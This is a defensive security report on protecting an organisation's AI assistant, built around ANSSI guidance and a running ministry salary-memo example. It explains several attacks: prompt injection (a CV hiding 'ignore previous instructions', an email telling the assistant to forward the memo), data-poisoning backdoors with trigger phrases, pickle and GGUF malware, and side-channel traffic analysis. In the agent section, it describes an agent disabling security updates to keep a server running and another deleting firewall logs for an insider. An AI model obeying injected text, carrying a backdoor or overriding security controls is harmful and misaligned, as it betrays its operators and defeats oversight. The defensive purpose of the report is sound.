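The mere presence of a person's record in a training set can be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on the files of its cancer patients, anyone who can confirm that a certain file was among them learns that patient's diagnosis. Researchers call this kind of attack membership inference. ANSSI warns that membership inference and cross-referencing with other datasets can partly undo the protection offered by anonymisation and synthetic data, the two usual ways to make a training set less sensitive.

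Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the attack under unusually good conditions. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on web text, so that they could compare models trained with and without a given text. Under typical training conditions, the attack beat guessing but never reached 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Against the largest model, it scored 0.553.

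That is reassuring for models trained in a single pass over a huge dataset, but less so for fine-tuning, where developers usually make several passes over a small one. When Hayes and colleagues trained one small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the attack's score rose from 0.620 to 0.744. They also found no correlation between the texts this attack could identify and the texts a model would repeat, so an organisation that tests for only one of these leaks learns little about the other.

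### One salary memo, two designs

Suppose the ministry described earlier has a confidential memo on senior staff salaries, which only the human resources (HR) director and a few colleagues may read. One version of its assistant uses a model fine-tuned on internal files, including the memo. The other keeps the memo in a RAG database with access controls. An employee who isn't allowed to read the memo asks both versions what the deputy director earns.

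| Step | Memo in the fine-tuning data | Memo in the access-controlled database |
|---|---|---|
| Login | The system checks that the employee may use the assistant | The system checks this and passes the employee's identity to the database |
| Search | No check on the memo is possible, because its content is already in the weights | The database compares the employee with the memo's access list and leaves the memo out |
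| Generation | The model answers from weights that the memo helped to shape | The model answers from documents that the employee may open |
| Result | The true salary, an invented one or no figure | No figure from the memo |
| If the ministry finds a mistake | It must retrain the model without the memo | It corrects the access list or deletes the record |

In the fine-tuned design, whether the employee gets the real salary depends partly on chance. If the salary appeared in only one memo, the experiments suggest that the model would probably not reproduce it. If it also appeared in budget tables, minutes and a dozen emails, the model could be much more likely to reproduce it. An invented salary is also a problem, because the employee can't tell it from a real one and may pass it on.

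The database design works only if the ministry sets it up properly. In R8, ANSSI asks the organisation to decide before the project starts which data goes into training, where it cannot manage access rights, and which goes into additional data, where it can. ANSSI adds that the tools must support these rights, for instance through role-based access. A common shortcut would be to let the assistant search with a single technical account that can open everything. Every employee could then see the same files as the HR director, regardless of the access list on the original memo. The index must also reflect changes in permissions. If it copies them once a month, someone who left the HR department on the 2nd could keep reading salaries for weeks.

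Retraining can undo access restrictions. For example, the HR director asks the assistant to summarise the memo, and the system saves the conversation. Six months later, a developer retrains the model on saved conversations, which puts the memo in the weights without anyone having chosen to do so. R8 therefore also covers when the organisation retrains the model and on what data, and ANSSI wants access rights reconsidered each time.

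Confidential documents are better kept in the database than used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is still useful for information that every user is allowed to know, such as the ministry's house style or its public procedures.

### Answers and logs

Filters give an organisation a second chance to catch a leak. In R25, ANSSI recommends the input and output filters described earlier, including a cap on answer length, and gives private details and project references as examples of what to remove. It also wants answers to contain only text, with no prediction scores. This advice fits the evidence on membership inference, since Hayes and colleagues' attack relied on a measure of how well the model predicts a given text, which an ordinary chat answer does not reveal.

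Filters cannot replace access rights. A filter that removes every salary figure would also stop the HR director from doing legitimate work, and one that looks for figures would miss "about twice what her assistant earns". A limit on answer length slows extraction but doesn't prevent it, because a patient user can keep asking, as Ahmed and colleagues did when they collected their books over many successive answers.

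The logs that ANSSI asks for in R29 can also leak sensitive data. When the HR director asks about the memo, a complete log contains the question, the passages that the system sent to the model and the answer. An IT administrator who isn't allowed to open the memo could read most of it in the log. ANSSI asks organisations to secure logged queries that contain sensitive data, and the CNIL rules it refers to also cover how long organisations may keep personal data.

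Less logging would reduce this exposure, but the organisation would lose records it needs after an incident. A reasonable compromise is to restrict access to the log as tightly as access to the most sensitive document the assistant can reach, and to delete entries on a fixed schedule. Logging is also a reason to provide an approved assistant. If an employee pastes a file into a personal account on a public chatbot, only the vendor has a record of the conversation.

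### Shared graphics processors

GPUs have their own memory, which holds the model and the text it is processing. If several applications share a GPU, a flaw in how the system separates them could let one read another's data. ANSSI therefore recommends dedicating GPUs to the AI system (R16). Several models may share them if all have the same sensitivity and security requirements. If an organisation uses virtual machines, ANSSI wants the hypervisors with access to the GPUs to serve only the AI system, or at least to have a hardware filter (an IOMMU) that restricts which virtual machine can reach the GPU's memory.

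The case for R16 is weaker than the case for the measures above. ANSSI cites no incident or experiment, only the general point that GPUs may process sensitive data. Dedicated hardware is also expensive, given the GPU costs that Campus Cyber's contributors faced. An organisation that handles defence or health data has good reason to pay for it. For an assistant that answers questions about the staff canteen and holiday rules, the IOMMU filter should be enough, and the money would be better spent on access rights in the database.

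### What encrypted traffic gives away

A side channel is a leak through some by-product of a computer's work, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. An attacker could, for example, use one to reconstruct an AI system's answer. In R17, ANSSI asks organisations to make sure that their AI system is not vulnerable to such leaks, but it doesn't say how.

Most chatbots have a side channel because they send an answer in small pieces as the model generates it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size or timing. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a government or another person on the same Wi-Fi network, therefore sees sizes and timings that depend on the answer.

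In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this sequence reveals the subject of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one to 28 models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained software to recognise the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone, and tested it on wordings not used in training.

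The attack worked on most of the models. When the results were projected to a more realistic situation, in which only one conversation in 10,000 is about the chosen subject, an observer could still pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms for 17 of the 28 models. Conversations with Google's and Amazon's models were harder to identify, possibly in Google's case because of how it groups output before sending it.

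The projection extrapolates from a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier. The method also detects only topics the observer has prepared for, and the study tested just one. An eavesdropper could not use it to read a salary in the ministry's traffic, but a foreign intelligence service might learn that officials had started asking about sanctions on a certain country. The researchers expect such attacks to improve with more data and longer conversations.

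Vendors can make the traffic harder to read by adding random padding to each piece, sending several words at once or mixing in fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or tried all three on versions of GPT-4o mini, one of the most exposed models. Each defence lowered the attack's score on their accuracy measure, where 100% is perfect, from about 98% to between 93% and 95%. They still think padding probably reduces the practical risk to an acceptable level for now. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. Some other providers declined or never replied.

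How an organisation can apply R17 therefore depends on whether it runs the assistant itself. A customer of an outside service can only ask the vendor whether it pads or groups its answers, and this question belongs with those about data retention and training. An organisation that runs its own assistant can go further and send each answer in one piece. An observer would then see only the total length and the delay, but staff would wait a few seconds longer for the first word.

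## How are models, software and training data from outside checked?

Most of the ministry's assistant described earlier would come from outside the ministry. Its model weights would probably come from a public website, most of its software from open-source libraries, and some of its documents from partners. An attacker could tamper with any of these before they reach the ministry.

| Outside part | How an attacker could tamper with it | What the customer can check |
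|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Publish a booby-trapped copy under a familiar name, or train a hidden behaviour into the model | The publisher, the file format and whether the file has changed |
| Software library | Steal a maintainer's publishing key and release a malicious version | The exact version, its age and its contents |
| Dataset | Plant text on web pages, or buy an expired web address that the dataset links to | The source and, for small datasets, the contents |
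| Outside service | Change its replies, for example by adding a link to a malicious site | Very little beyond the contract, because the customer never receives the files |

As well as the map in R2, ANSSI recommends that organisations assess how far to trust each outside library and module (R3) and each outside source of data (R4). R4 covers data used to train a model, test it or enrich its answers. ANSSI provides no scale for these assessments. For datasets, it refers to criteria from the CNIL and to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposes documenting where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for.

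### Model files that run code when opened

A model file is mostly a very large set of numbers that a program only needs to read, but some file formats also allow code to run when the file is loaded. In R6, ANSSI recommends that organisations use secure formats such as safetensors and forbid insecure ones such as pickle.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving almost any object to a file, and developers have often used it for model weights. Suppose a developer downloads a pickle file that an attacker has altered:

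1. The developer's program opens the file with Python's pickle loader.
2. The loader treats the file as a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object and carries them out in order. Most are harmless, such as creating a list or adding a number to it.
3. Pickle also has an instruction that fetches a Python function by name, and another that runs the function with inputs from the file. Ordinary model files use both, for example to turn stored numbers back into a table of weights.
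4. The attacker has used the same two instructions to fetch the function that runs operating-system commands and to give it a command that downloads malware.
5. The loader runs the command with the developer's own permissions. It then finishes loading the weights, and the model works normally.

The attack succeeds before anyone has asked the model a question, so testing the model's answers would not prevent it.

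A safetensors file contains no instructions. Its header lists each table of weights by name, with its dimensions, number type and position in the file, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker can still change the numbers, but the format has no way to name or run a function.

A model download can contain malware even if its weights file is safe. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake Llama model on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's Python files. Anyone who loaded the model with the setting that allows a repository's own code to run would have run a password stealer before the software read any weights. An AI agent had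 built the malware and exposed its own keys by testing it on itself. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

Leaving that setting off should block this route, but the software that enforces it can have bugs. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in a Hugging Face library for image models. A malicious repository could use them to run code on any machine that loaded it.

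Attackers have also abused GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, which the software applies to every question. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers in the file, after the model's weights, and changed the template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. There were probably fewer victims than the title suggests, because the hidden program does nothing until someone runs that command.

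Five models out of 3.27 million is very few, although a scan finds only the techniques it is designed to detect. R6 is still worth following because it takes almost no effort when a model is available in safetensors. An organisation should also leave repository code switched off and first open an unfamiliar model on a machine with no passwords and no internet connection.

### How a trusted library became malicious

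LiteLLM is a Python library that lets an application use models from many providers through one interface. Most organisations would have trusted it under R3, because it was well known and had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Mozilla.ai's *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions that stole cloud credentials, database passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them.

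The attackers got in through LiteLLM's own suppliers. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the public index that distributes most Python libraries, traces the attack to a compromise involving Trivy, a security scanner. The compromise exposed a token that let the attackers publish releases under LiteLLM's name. The first user reported the malware after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the releases 2 hours and 32 minutes after their upload. By then, they had been downloaded more than 119,000 times.

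PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version automatically. It recommends two defences against this:

- **Lock files.** A lock file lists the exact version of each library together with a hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. The installer rejects anything that doesn't match.
- **Cooldowns.** The installer ignores any release that is less than, say, three days old, which gives researchers time to find malware.

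Either measure would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM releases, if nobody had updated the lock file during those two and a half hours. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises organisations to combine it with a scanner that flags known vulnerabilities. For the ministry, a three-day delay with an exception for security fixes is a very good compromise.

Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have helped, because the packages on PyPI did not match it. In a similar attack, described in LiteLLM's *Security Update*, PyPI carried a backdoored version of Mistral AI's software that Mistral had never released. Assessing a project once under R3 is therefore not enough, and an organisation also has to control which release it installs.

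### What a hash or signature proves

ANSSI recommends checking the integrity of training data throughout the training cycle, for instance by verifying the hash or signature of each file (R19). It also recommends regularly checking the trained model's files and the scripts and programs that the system needs (R20).

A hash works like a fingerprint for a file. The ministry could record the hash of its weights file on the day it approves the model, then recalculate it each time the system starts. If an intruder has changed even one weight, the two hashes will differ. The ministry must keep the recorded hash somewhere the intruder can't edit, or the intruder could replace both the file and its recorded hash.

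The same problem affects downloads. A hash on the same website as the model can reveal a damaged file, but an attacker who controlled the website could change the hash too. Attackers do target such sites. Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that it had suffered a cyberattack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *This one was different from anything we had handled before*).

A digital signature adds a link to a particular key. If it is valid, the holder of that key signed this exact file and nobody has changed it since. It does not prove any of the following:

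- that the key's owner signed the file, because someone may have stolen the key;
- that the signer is trustworthy, because an attacker can create a key and sign malware with it;
- that the model is harmless, because an honest developer may have trained it on poisoned data without knowing.

LiteLLM's stolen token was a publishing password rather than a signing key, but it also allowed a malicious release to come from the official source. PyPI now encourages projects to use "Trusted Publishers", which replace permanent tokens with short-lived ones and let users see whether a release came through the project's usual process. LiteLLM has since adopted this. It makes a stolen token much less useful, though an attacker who takes over the release process could still publish malware that appears legitimate.

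### Training data from the web

*AI Data Security*, a May 2025 guide from the NSA and its partners, covers three risks: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Its advice on the supply chain is the most specific and depends on how the dataset was assembled.

Some very large datasets consist partly of links to material on other people's websites. When the domain of one of those sites expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the content, so later users download something different from what the curator saw. The NSA calls this split-view poisoning and puts the cost of gaining enough control over a dataset to poison it at roughly $1,000, or as little as $60 in some cases. To prevent it, curators can publish a hash of every item so that users can discard anything that no longer matches.

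Other datasets are snapshots of sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at predictable times, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before one. The snapshot then includes the edit even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. The guide cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. It suggests that sites randomise the order in which they copy pages, or freeze edits until reviewers have checked them.

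Text gathered directly from the open web has not been curated, and there is no original version to compare it with. The NSA advises organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it. This is reasonable for a ministry's own fine-tuning but helps little with a bought model, whose developer has probably already used web data. For bought models, the guide suggests asking the supplier to certify that its training data contained no known compromised material. This is a weak guarantee, because a supplier that never checked its data could truthfully sign it.

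Once the data is in-house, the NSA advises organisations to sign the original version, have each person sign any later changes they make, and keep the records in a database where people can add entries but not change existing ones. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should stop the run and investigate. These measures would help an investigator find out who added a bad document and when.

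Drift happens without an attacker, when the data a system receives becomes different from its training data. The guide suggests that a slow decline in performance probably means drift, while a sudden change is more likely to mean an attack. This test is unreliable, because one of the guide's own examples of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, would cause a sudden change, and a well-made backdoor causes no visible change until someone uses it.

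### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The experiment with 250 malicious documents that ANSSI cited in its 2026 threat summary came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) examined whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data or only a fixed number of documents. Larger models train on more text, so if attackers needed a fixed share, poisoning would become harder as models grew.

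The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens (pieces of words) of text per parameter. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points. For the two smaller sizes, they also tested half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise. They compared the perplexity of the model's output, roughly how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

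The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The result also held for a more worrying behaviour, when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. This conflicts with an NSA suggestion from five months earlier that developers add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples. In another of the team's tests, further training on clean data after the poisoning did weaken a backdoor, so the order of training may matter more than the proportions of clean and poisoned data.

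The experiment is still some way from a real attack on a commercial model:

- The main backdoor only produced gibberish, and the researchers don't know whether more complex behaviour, such as malicious actions by an agent, would need more documents.
- They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. Earlier studies disagree on this.
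- The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.
- The researchers added the documents directly, and a developer's filters could fairly easily catch pages of random text.

Even so, the study means the ministry can't rely on a huge training set to dilute poisoned data. The ministry can't inspect its supplier's training data, but it can control its own. It should restrict who can add documents to a fine-tuning set and have someone read new contributions from outside. The hash checks in R19 won't detect a poisoned file that was already in the set when the first hash was calculated.

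### An inventory of the system

When the news about LiteLLM broke, organisations first had to find out whether they used it, possibly as a hidden part of another product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components and how they depend on each other. With one, organisations can check this with a quick search.

An ordinary SBOM doesn't describe how a model was trained or where its data came from. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group therefore published its minimum elements for AI in May 2026, with 50 fields in seven clusters. The table shows some of these fields, with invented entries for the ministry's RAG assistant.

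| Cluster | Sample fields | Entry for the ministry's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Author, date and signature of the inventory | Ministry IT department, 3 November 2026, signed |
| System-level properties | Components, data flow, intended use | Interface, filters, vector database and model; questions go to the database, then the model; search of internal files |
| Models | Producer, version, hash, training method | Open-weight model from an outside supplier, version 2.1; SHA-256 hash recorded; no fine-tuning by the ministry |
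| Dataset properties | Provenance, sensitivity, licence | Ministry files: internal, some personal data. Supplier's training data: unknown |
| Infrastructure | Software and hardware needed to run the system | Python libraries with exact versions; link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | Controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Role-based access, input and output filters; link to the supplier's security notices |
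| Key performance indicators | Security metrics, operational performance | Results of attack tests; uptime |

The "unknown" entry helps the ministry work out what to ask its supplier. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the agency published in July with 17 partners including ANSSI, asks SBOM authors to state whether missing information is unknown to them or deliberately withheld.

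The July document covers software in general and replaces an American list from 2021. New fields include each component's hash and licence and the inventory author's signature. The inventory should also list every component, including the components of components, whereas the old list required only the top level. The document adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 text, whose fields supplement the general ones. The ministry therefore needs both. For an attack like the one on LiteLLM, the general list would be more useful, because LiteLLM is ordinary software.

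A signed inventory can still be wrong. According to CISA, the signature shows that the inventory hasn't changed since its author created it, but checking that it is accurate and complete takes other methods, such as tools that analyse the finished program.

#### Is the G7 list practical?

The G7 fields are voluntary, and ANSSI expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). Some suppliers will need an ordinary SBOM anyway, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires one in the technical documentation for products with digital elements.

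Specialists quoted in CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'* welcomed the G7 list but had reservations. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber questioned how easily organisations could implement it. Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats thought it covered 80 to 90% of what was needed but did not deal adequately with what happens while the system is in use (run time). Both have built tools that generate such inventories, so they know the practical problems but also have a commercial interest.

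Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, objected to the document's name. He said the document lists types of data that could be useful, but "these aren't the minimum elements". He also found many of the clusters hard to measure or define consistently across organisations, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reported.

These criticisms are fair. Two people would record a model's version and hash identically, but "security metrics" could mean almost anything. The run-time gap is particularly clear in a RAG assistant, whose answers depend on documents that may change every day. The inventory can record that a document database exists, but not which document the system retrieved for a given answer, so the ministry still needs the logs described earlier. The G7 group also considered including a field for a system's level of autonomy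 but left it out, although it recognised that this information could help in judging the damage from a compromise.

A small organisation should start its inventory with the fields that help in an emergency: the name, version, producer and hash of every model and library, and the source of every dataset. A list of 50 fields that nobody reads would waste effort. The organisation should then connect the inventory to a vulnerability scanner, because the G7 agencies say that an inventory alone is not enough.

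### Code written by AI

Code from an AI model is also an outside component, even though it arrives in small pieces. ANSSI warns that it may contain vulnerabilities, or even backdoors if an attacker has compromised the model. Under R30, organisations should:

- stop AI-written code from running automatically in the development environment or entering the code repository without approval;
- use a tool that finds and helps correct flaws in it;
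- check that the libraries it refers to are harmless;
- have a person regularly check the quality of the code that the AI produces for demanding standard requests.

R32 adds training for developers, so that they know the risks and write better requests. One technique is to scan the first version of the code and ask the AI to fix the flaws the scanner finds. R31, mentioned earlier, is the advice against using AI to write blocks of code for cryptography, access rights and sensitive data. A block is a complete unit, such as a whole function or script, so a developer could still accept a suggested line.

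AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, often through agents that run a program, read the errors and try again. R30, which ANSSI wrote in April 2024, rules this out by banning automatic execution. A better rule today would let the agent run code in an isolated environment with no passwords and no access to live systems, but still require human approval for anything that enters the main repository. Lock files and cooldowns are especially important with agents, because an agent may install libraries without anyone watching, and the LiteLLM malware ran as soon as someone installed it.

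The evidence behind R31 is also old. ANSSI cites reports by the security company Snyk and a 2022 Stanford paper as examples of research on flaws in AI-written code, but neither can show how secure current models' code is. The laboratories' experience is not good evidence against R31 either. It shows that AI-written code is useful on a large scale, but it doesn't show how often an AI gets a permission check wrong, and the laboratories have security engineers who can review the code.

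These modules should still be treated differently because their worst errors are hard to notice. If the ministry's assistant wrongly lets former HR staff open the salary memo, it still works for everyone who should have access, and ordinary tests will pass. Encryption with a predictable key also looks the same to users as encryption with a secure one. Human programmers make these mistakes too, which is why security specialists have long advised them to use established cryptographic libraries instead of writing their own.

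The advice on cryptography should therefore stay, for people as well as for AI. For access rights and sensitive data, a ban on AI-written code is now too strict, and it would cover almost every module in a system like the ministry's assistant. It would be more sensible to let AI draft the code, provided someone who understands the module reviews all of it and the tests include users the system should refuse. An organisation that has nobody able to do this review should follow R31 as written. A second AI model can help the reviewer, preferably one from a different supplier, since a backdoored model might overlook its own backdoor.

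## What may the system read and do, and on whose authority?

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the employee's question and any documents the system has looked up as one stream of text, and it predicts the next words from all of it. Text in an email or on a web page can therefore act as a command, which makes prompt injection possible.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for an interview, and the model may follow it.

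Suppose the ministry described earlier connects its assistant to email, and the HR director asks for a summary of the morning's messages. One message, from an outsider, contains hidden text telling the assistant to find the memo on senior salaries and forward it to an outside address. The memo's access list doesn't prevent this, because the assistant is working for the HR director, who is entitled to open the memo. Whether the salaries leak depends on whether the model follows the hidden instructions and what the assistant is able to do.

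### No complete fix for prompt injection

Web developers have dealt with a similar problem, SQL injection, since the 1990s. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database never treats the input as a command.

David C argued in December 2025 that language models may never get an equivalent fix. Developers can train a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, and they can mark outside text as data or try to detect attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but none creates a real boundary, because nothing inside the model separates instructions from data. He suggests that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

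Germany's BSI had reached a similar view a month earlier in a guide to evasion attacks, which include prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's safeguards). The agency writes that there is currently "no single bullet proof solution", as quoted in The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*. The article also reports that Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and that hidden instructions in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

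The BSI took its countermeasures from public sources and checked that they already exist in tools or software libraries, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026). Paganini (2025), in *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, lists several, including filters for malicious content and a step in which the user confirms an action before the system carries it out. The BSI also suggests a basic starting package that includes minimising the model's permissions, according to ayedo's *BSI*, a company blog post.

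Tests support the agencies' pessimism. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to break 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They adapted their attacks to each defence instead of reusing a fixed list, and they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

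The researchers could make many attempts, whereas someone who emails a ministry may get only a few before anyone notices. Newer models may also resist better than those of 2025. But the gap between the designers' figures and the researchers' is so large that a buyer should ignore a vendor's test results unless the testers adapted their attacks to the product. David C advises particular caution about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and about filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same instruction endlessly. The input filter in R25 is still useful against crude attacks, but the ministry can't rely on it to keep the salary memo from leaking.

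### Limiting what an attacker can do

The agencies recommend much the same approach for AI that organisations already use against fraudulent emails. Organisations train their staff, but they also require a second signature on large payments, so that one employee's mistake isn't enough to lose the money.

David C tells designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and to ask what the worst result would be. Ordinary software, which follows fixed rules, should enforce the limits. He also likes a rule from a discussion on the social network X that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. In the ministry's case, the assistant would lose access to the memo and outgoing mail as soon as it opened the outsider's message, so obeying the hidden text would achieve nothing.

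This rule would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", as its author acknowledged, according to the news site The Record. For example, an assistant that had just read a citizen's letter could no longer look up the internal file it needed for the reply.

The ministry could recover some of this usefulness by splitting the assistant's work. One part would plan the steps using only the employee's request. Another part, without any tools, would read the letter and return specific details, such as a case number. A malicious letter could still supply the wrong case number, but it could not add a new step such as "forward the salary memo". Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published such a design in 2025. David C counts it among the first major publications on the approach.

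ANSSI's guide predates most of this discussion, but six of its recommendations limit the same kind of damage.

| Recommendation | What ANSSI asks for | Effect on the ministry's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| R9 | No automatic execution of critical actions | It can draft a public statement, but a person publishes it |
| R10 | Tight control of administrators' and developers' access | Nobody can connect it to a new application without approval |
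| R26 | Documented, filtered, authorised and logged connections to other software | It can reach the mail server and the document database, but not the payroll system |
| R27 | Few or no automatic actions after the system reads uncontrolled text | An incoming email cannot cause it to send one |
| R28 | A separate zone for the AI system | An intruder who takes it over cannot easily move to other systems |
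| R35 | Regular reviews of what bought-in AI tools can open | The IT department notices if an update has opened new folders |

Whether R9 applies depends on what an action would do. ANSSI's examples of critical actions include bank transactions, public content and physical effects on people on the business side, and reconfiguring the network and creating privileged users on the technical side. A person must approve these actions even when a trusted administrator requests them, because models also make mistakes when no one is attacking them.

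R27 depends on where the text came from, so it covers actions that would not count as critical under R9. Forwarding one email is a minor action in most offices, but it would be enough to leak the memo. Once the model has read an employee's request and an outsider's email together, it is hard to tell which one triggered an action. The safest approach is to treat the whole conversation as untrusted from the moment an outside document enters it.

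Under R26, ANSSI recommends encrypting and authenticating each connection and having the receiving system check authorisation. The document database should verify that a request comes from the assistant, and then that the assistant is allowed to access the requested file. Network filtering alone wouldn't protect the memo, because the assistant has a legitimate connection to the mail server. The mail server would also need its own rule, such as letting the assistant send messages only to addresses inside the ministry.

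R10 covers the people who could remove all these limits. ANSSI asks organisations to define which operations are privileged, such as retraining the model, changing a dataset, adding a connection or moving to another host, and to require approval for each. Administrators should use dedicated accounts and workstations, with temporary access tokens and only the rights they need. ANSSI also wants the development environment to be as secure as production. An attacker who can edit the assistant's code can change what it does without using prompt injection.

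R35 is for customers of outside AI tools that connect to email, shared documents, code repositories or recorded meetings. They should review the tool's settings as soon as they activate it, because the defaults may be too open, and regularly after that, since updates can change who sees what. ANSSI gives "every month" only as an example. Monthly reviews are reasonable for a tool that can open everyone's mailbox, but an update could arrive the day after a review, so an automatic alert when permissions change would also be valuable.

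### Zero trust

Under zero trust, each system continuously verifies the identity and permissions of any user or program that contacts it, even from inside the network. Many organisations still treat their internal network as safe, so a program that has logged in once can communicate freely with other programs there.

ANSSI and the BSI applied this idea to language models in their joint paper of August 2025. They warn against blindly trusting the outputs and automated actions of a system that prompt injection may have compromised, according to Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). An assistant is therefore not trustworthy just because it runs on the ministry's own servers. Universidad de los Andes' catalogue entry for the paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, names its six principles, which the examples below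 apply to the ministry.

| Principle | Example for the ministry's assistant |
|---|---|
| Authentication and authorisation | The database checks the employee's rights at every search |
| Input and output restrictions | The system removes hidden text from emails and web links from answers |
| Sandboxing | Code that the model writes runs in a closed environment |
| Monitoring, reporting and controlling | Repeated failed attempts to open a file raise an alert |
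| Threat intelligence | The security team follows reports of new attacks |
| Awareness | Staff learn that an email can give the assistant orders |

The paper does not prescribe particular technologies, so an architect can use it with almost any product, but a buyer can't simply require "compliance" with it in a contract. In the presentation *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben*, BSI official Kühn (2025) adds that fully autonomous operation without human oversight is not advisable. The two agencies accept that "residual risks may remain" even if an organisation follows all six principles.

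### The agent guidance of May 2026

Agents make all of this more urgent, because they may carry out dozens of steps before anyone looks. Some agents also create further agents to handle parts of a task. The six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain that wrote Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* sort the risks into five classes:

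- **Privilege.** The agent has more access than its task requires. A calendar bot, for instance, can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.
- **Design and configuration.** The system was set up badly. It may check permissions once at start-up and keep relying on an old "allow" after the situation has changed.
- **Behaviour.** The agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody wanted. Told to maximise a server's uptime, it disables security updates because they require a restart.
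- **Structure.** Problems spread through connected agents and tools. One agent invents a fact, and the next agent acts on it.
- **Accountability.** After a wrong payment, investigators can't tell which of several agents caused it, because each made a small part of the decision.

The classes of risk overlap. As an example of a behaviour risk, the agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has permission to change files across the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agent did what the insider asked, so the main fault is that it could delete logs and did so for someone outside the privileged IT group. Training the agent to behave better would leave that fault in place.

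The agencies recommend a long list of controls, and four of them do most of the work.

Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, meaning a key or certificate that proves which agent is making a request. The organisation keeps a register of its agents and refuses requests from any agent that isn't on it. If several agents share one password, anyone who steals it can pose as any of them, and the logs won't show which agent acted.

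A central service should check identity and permission for every request while the agent is running. For privileged actions, the agent should receive temporary credentials when it needs them. This prevents the agent from relying on an outdated approval, so when an administrator withdraws a permission, the change takes effect at the next call.

Actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, should require a person's approval. The designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Requests to delete logs should stay in quarantine until a person reviews them.

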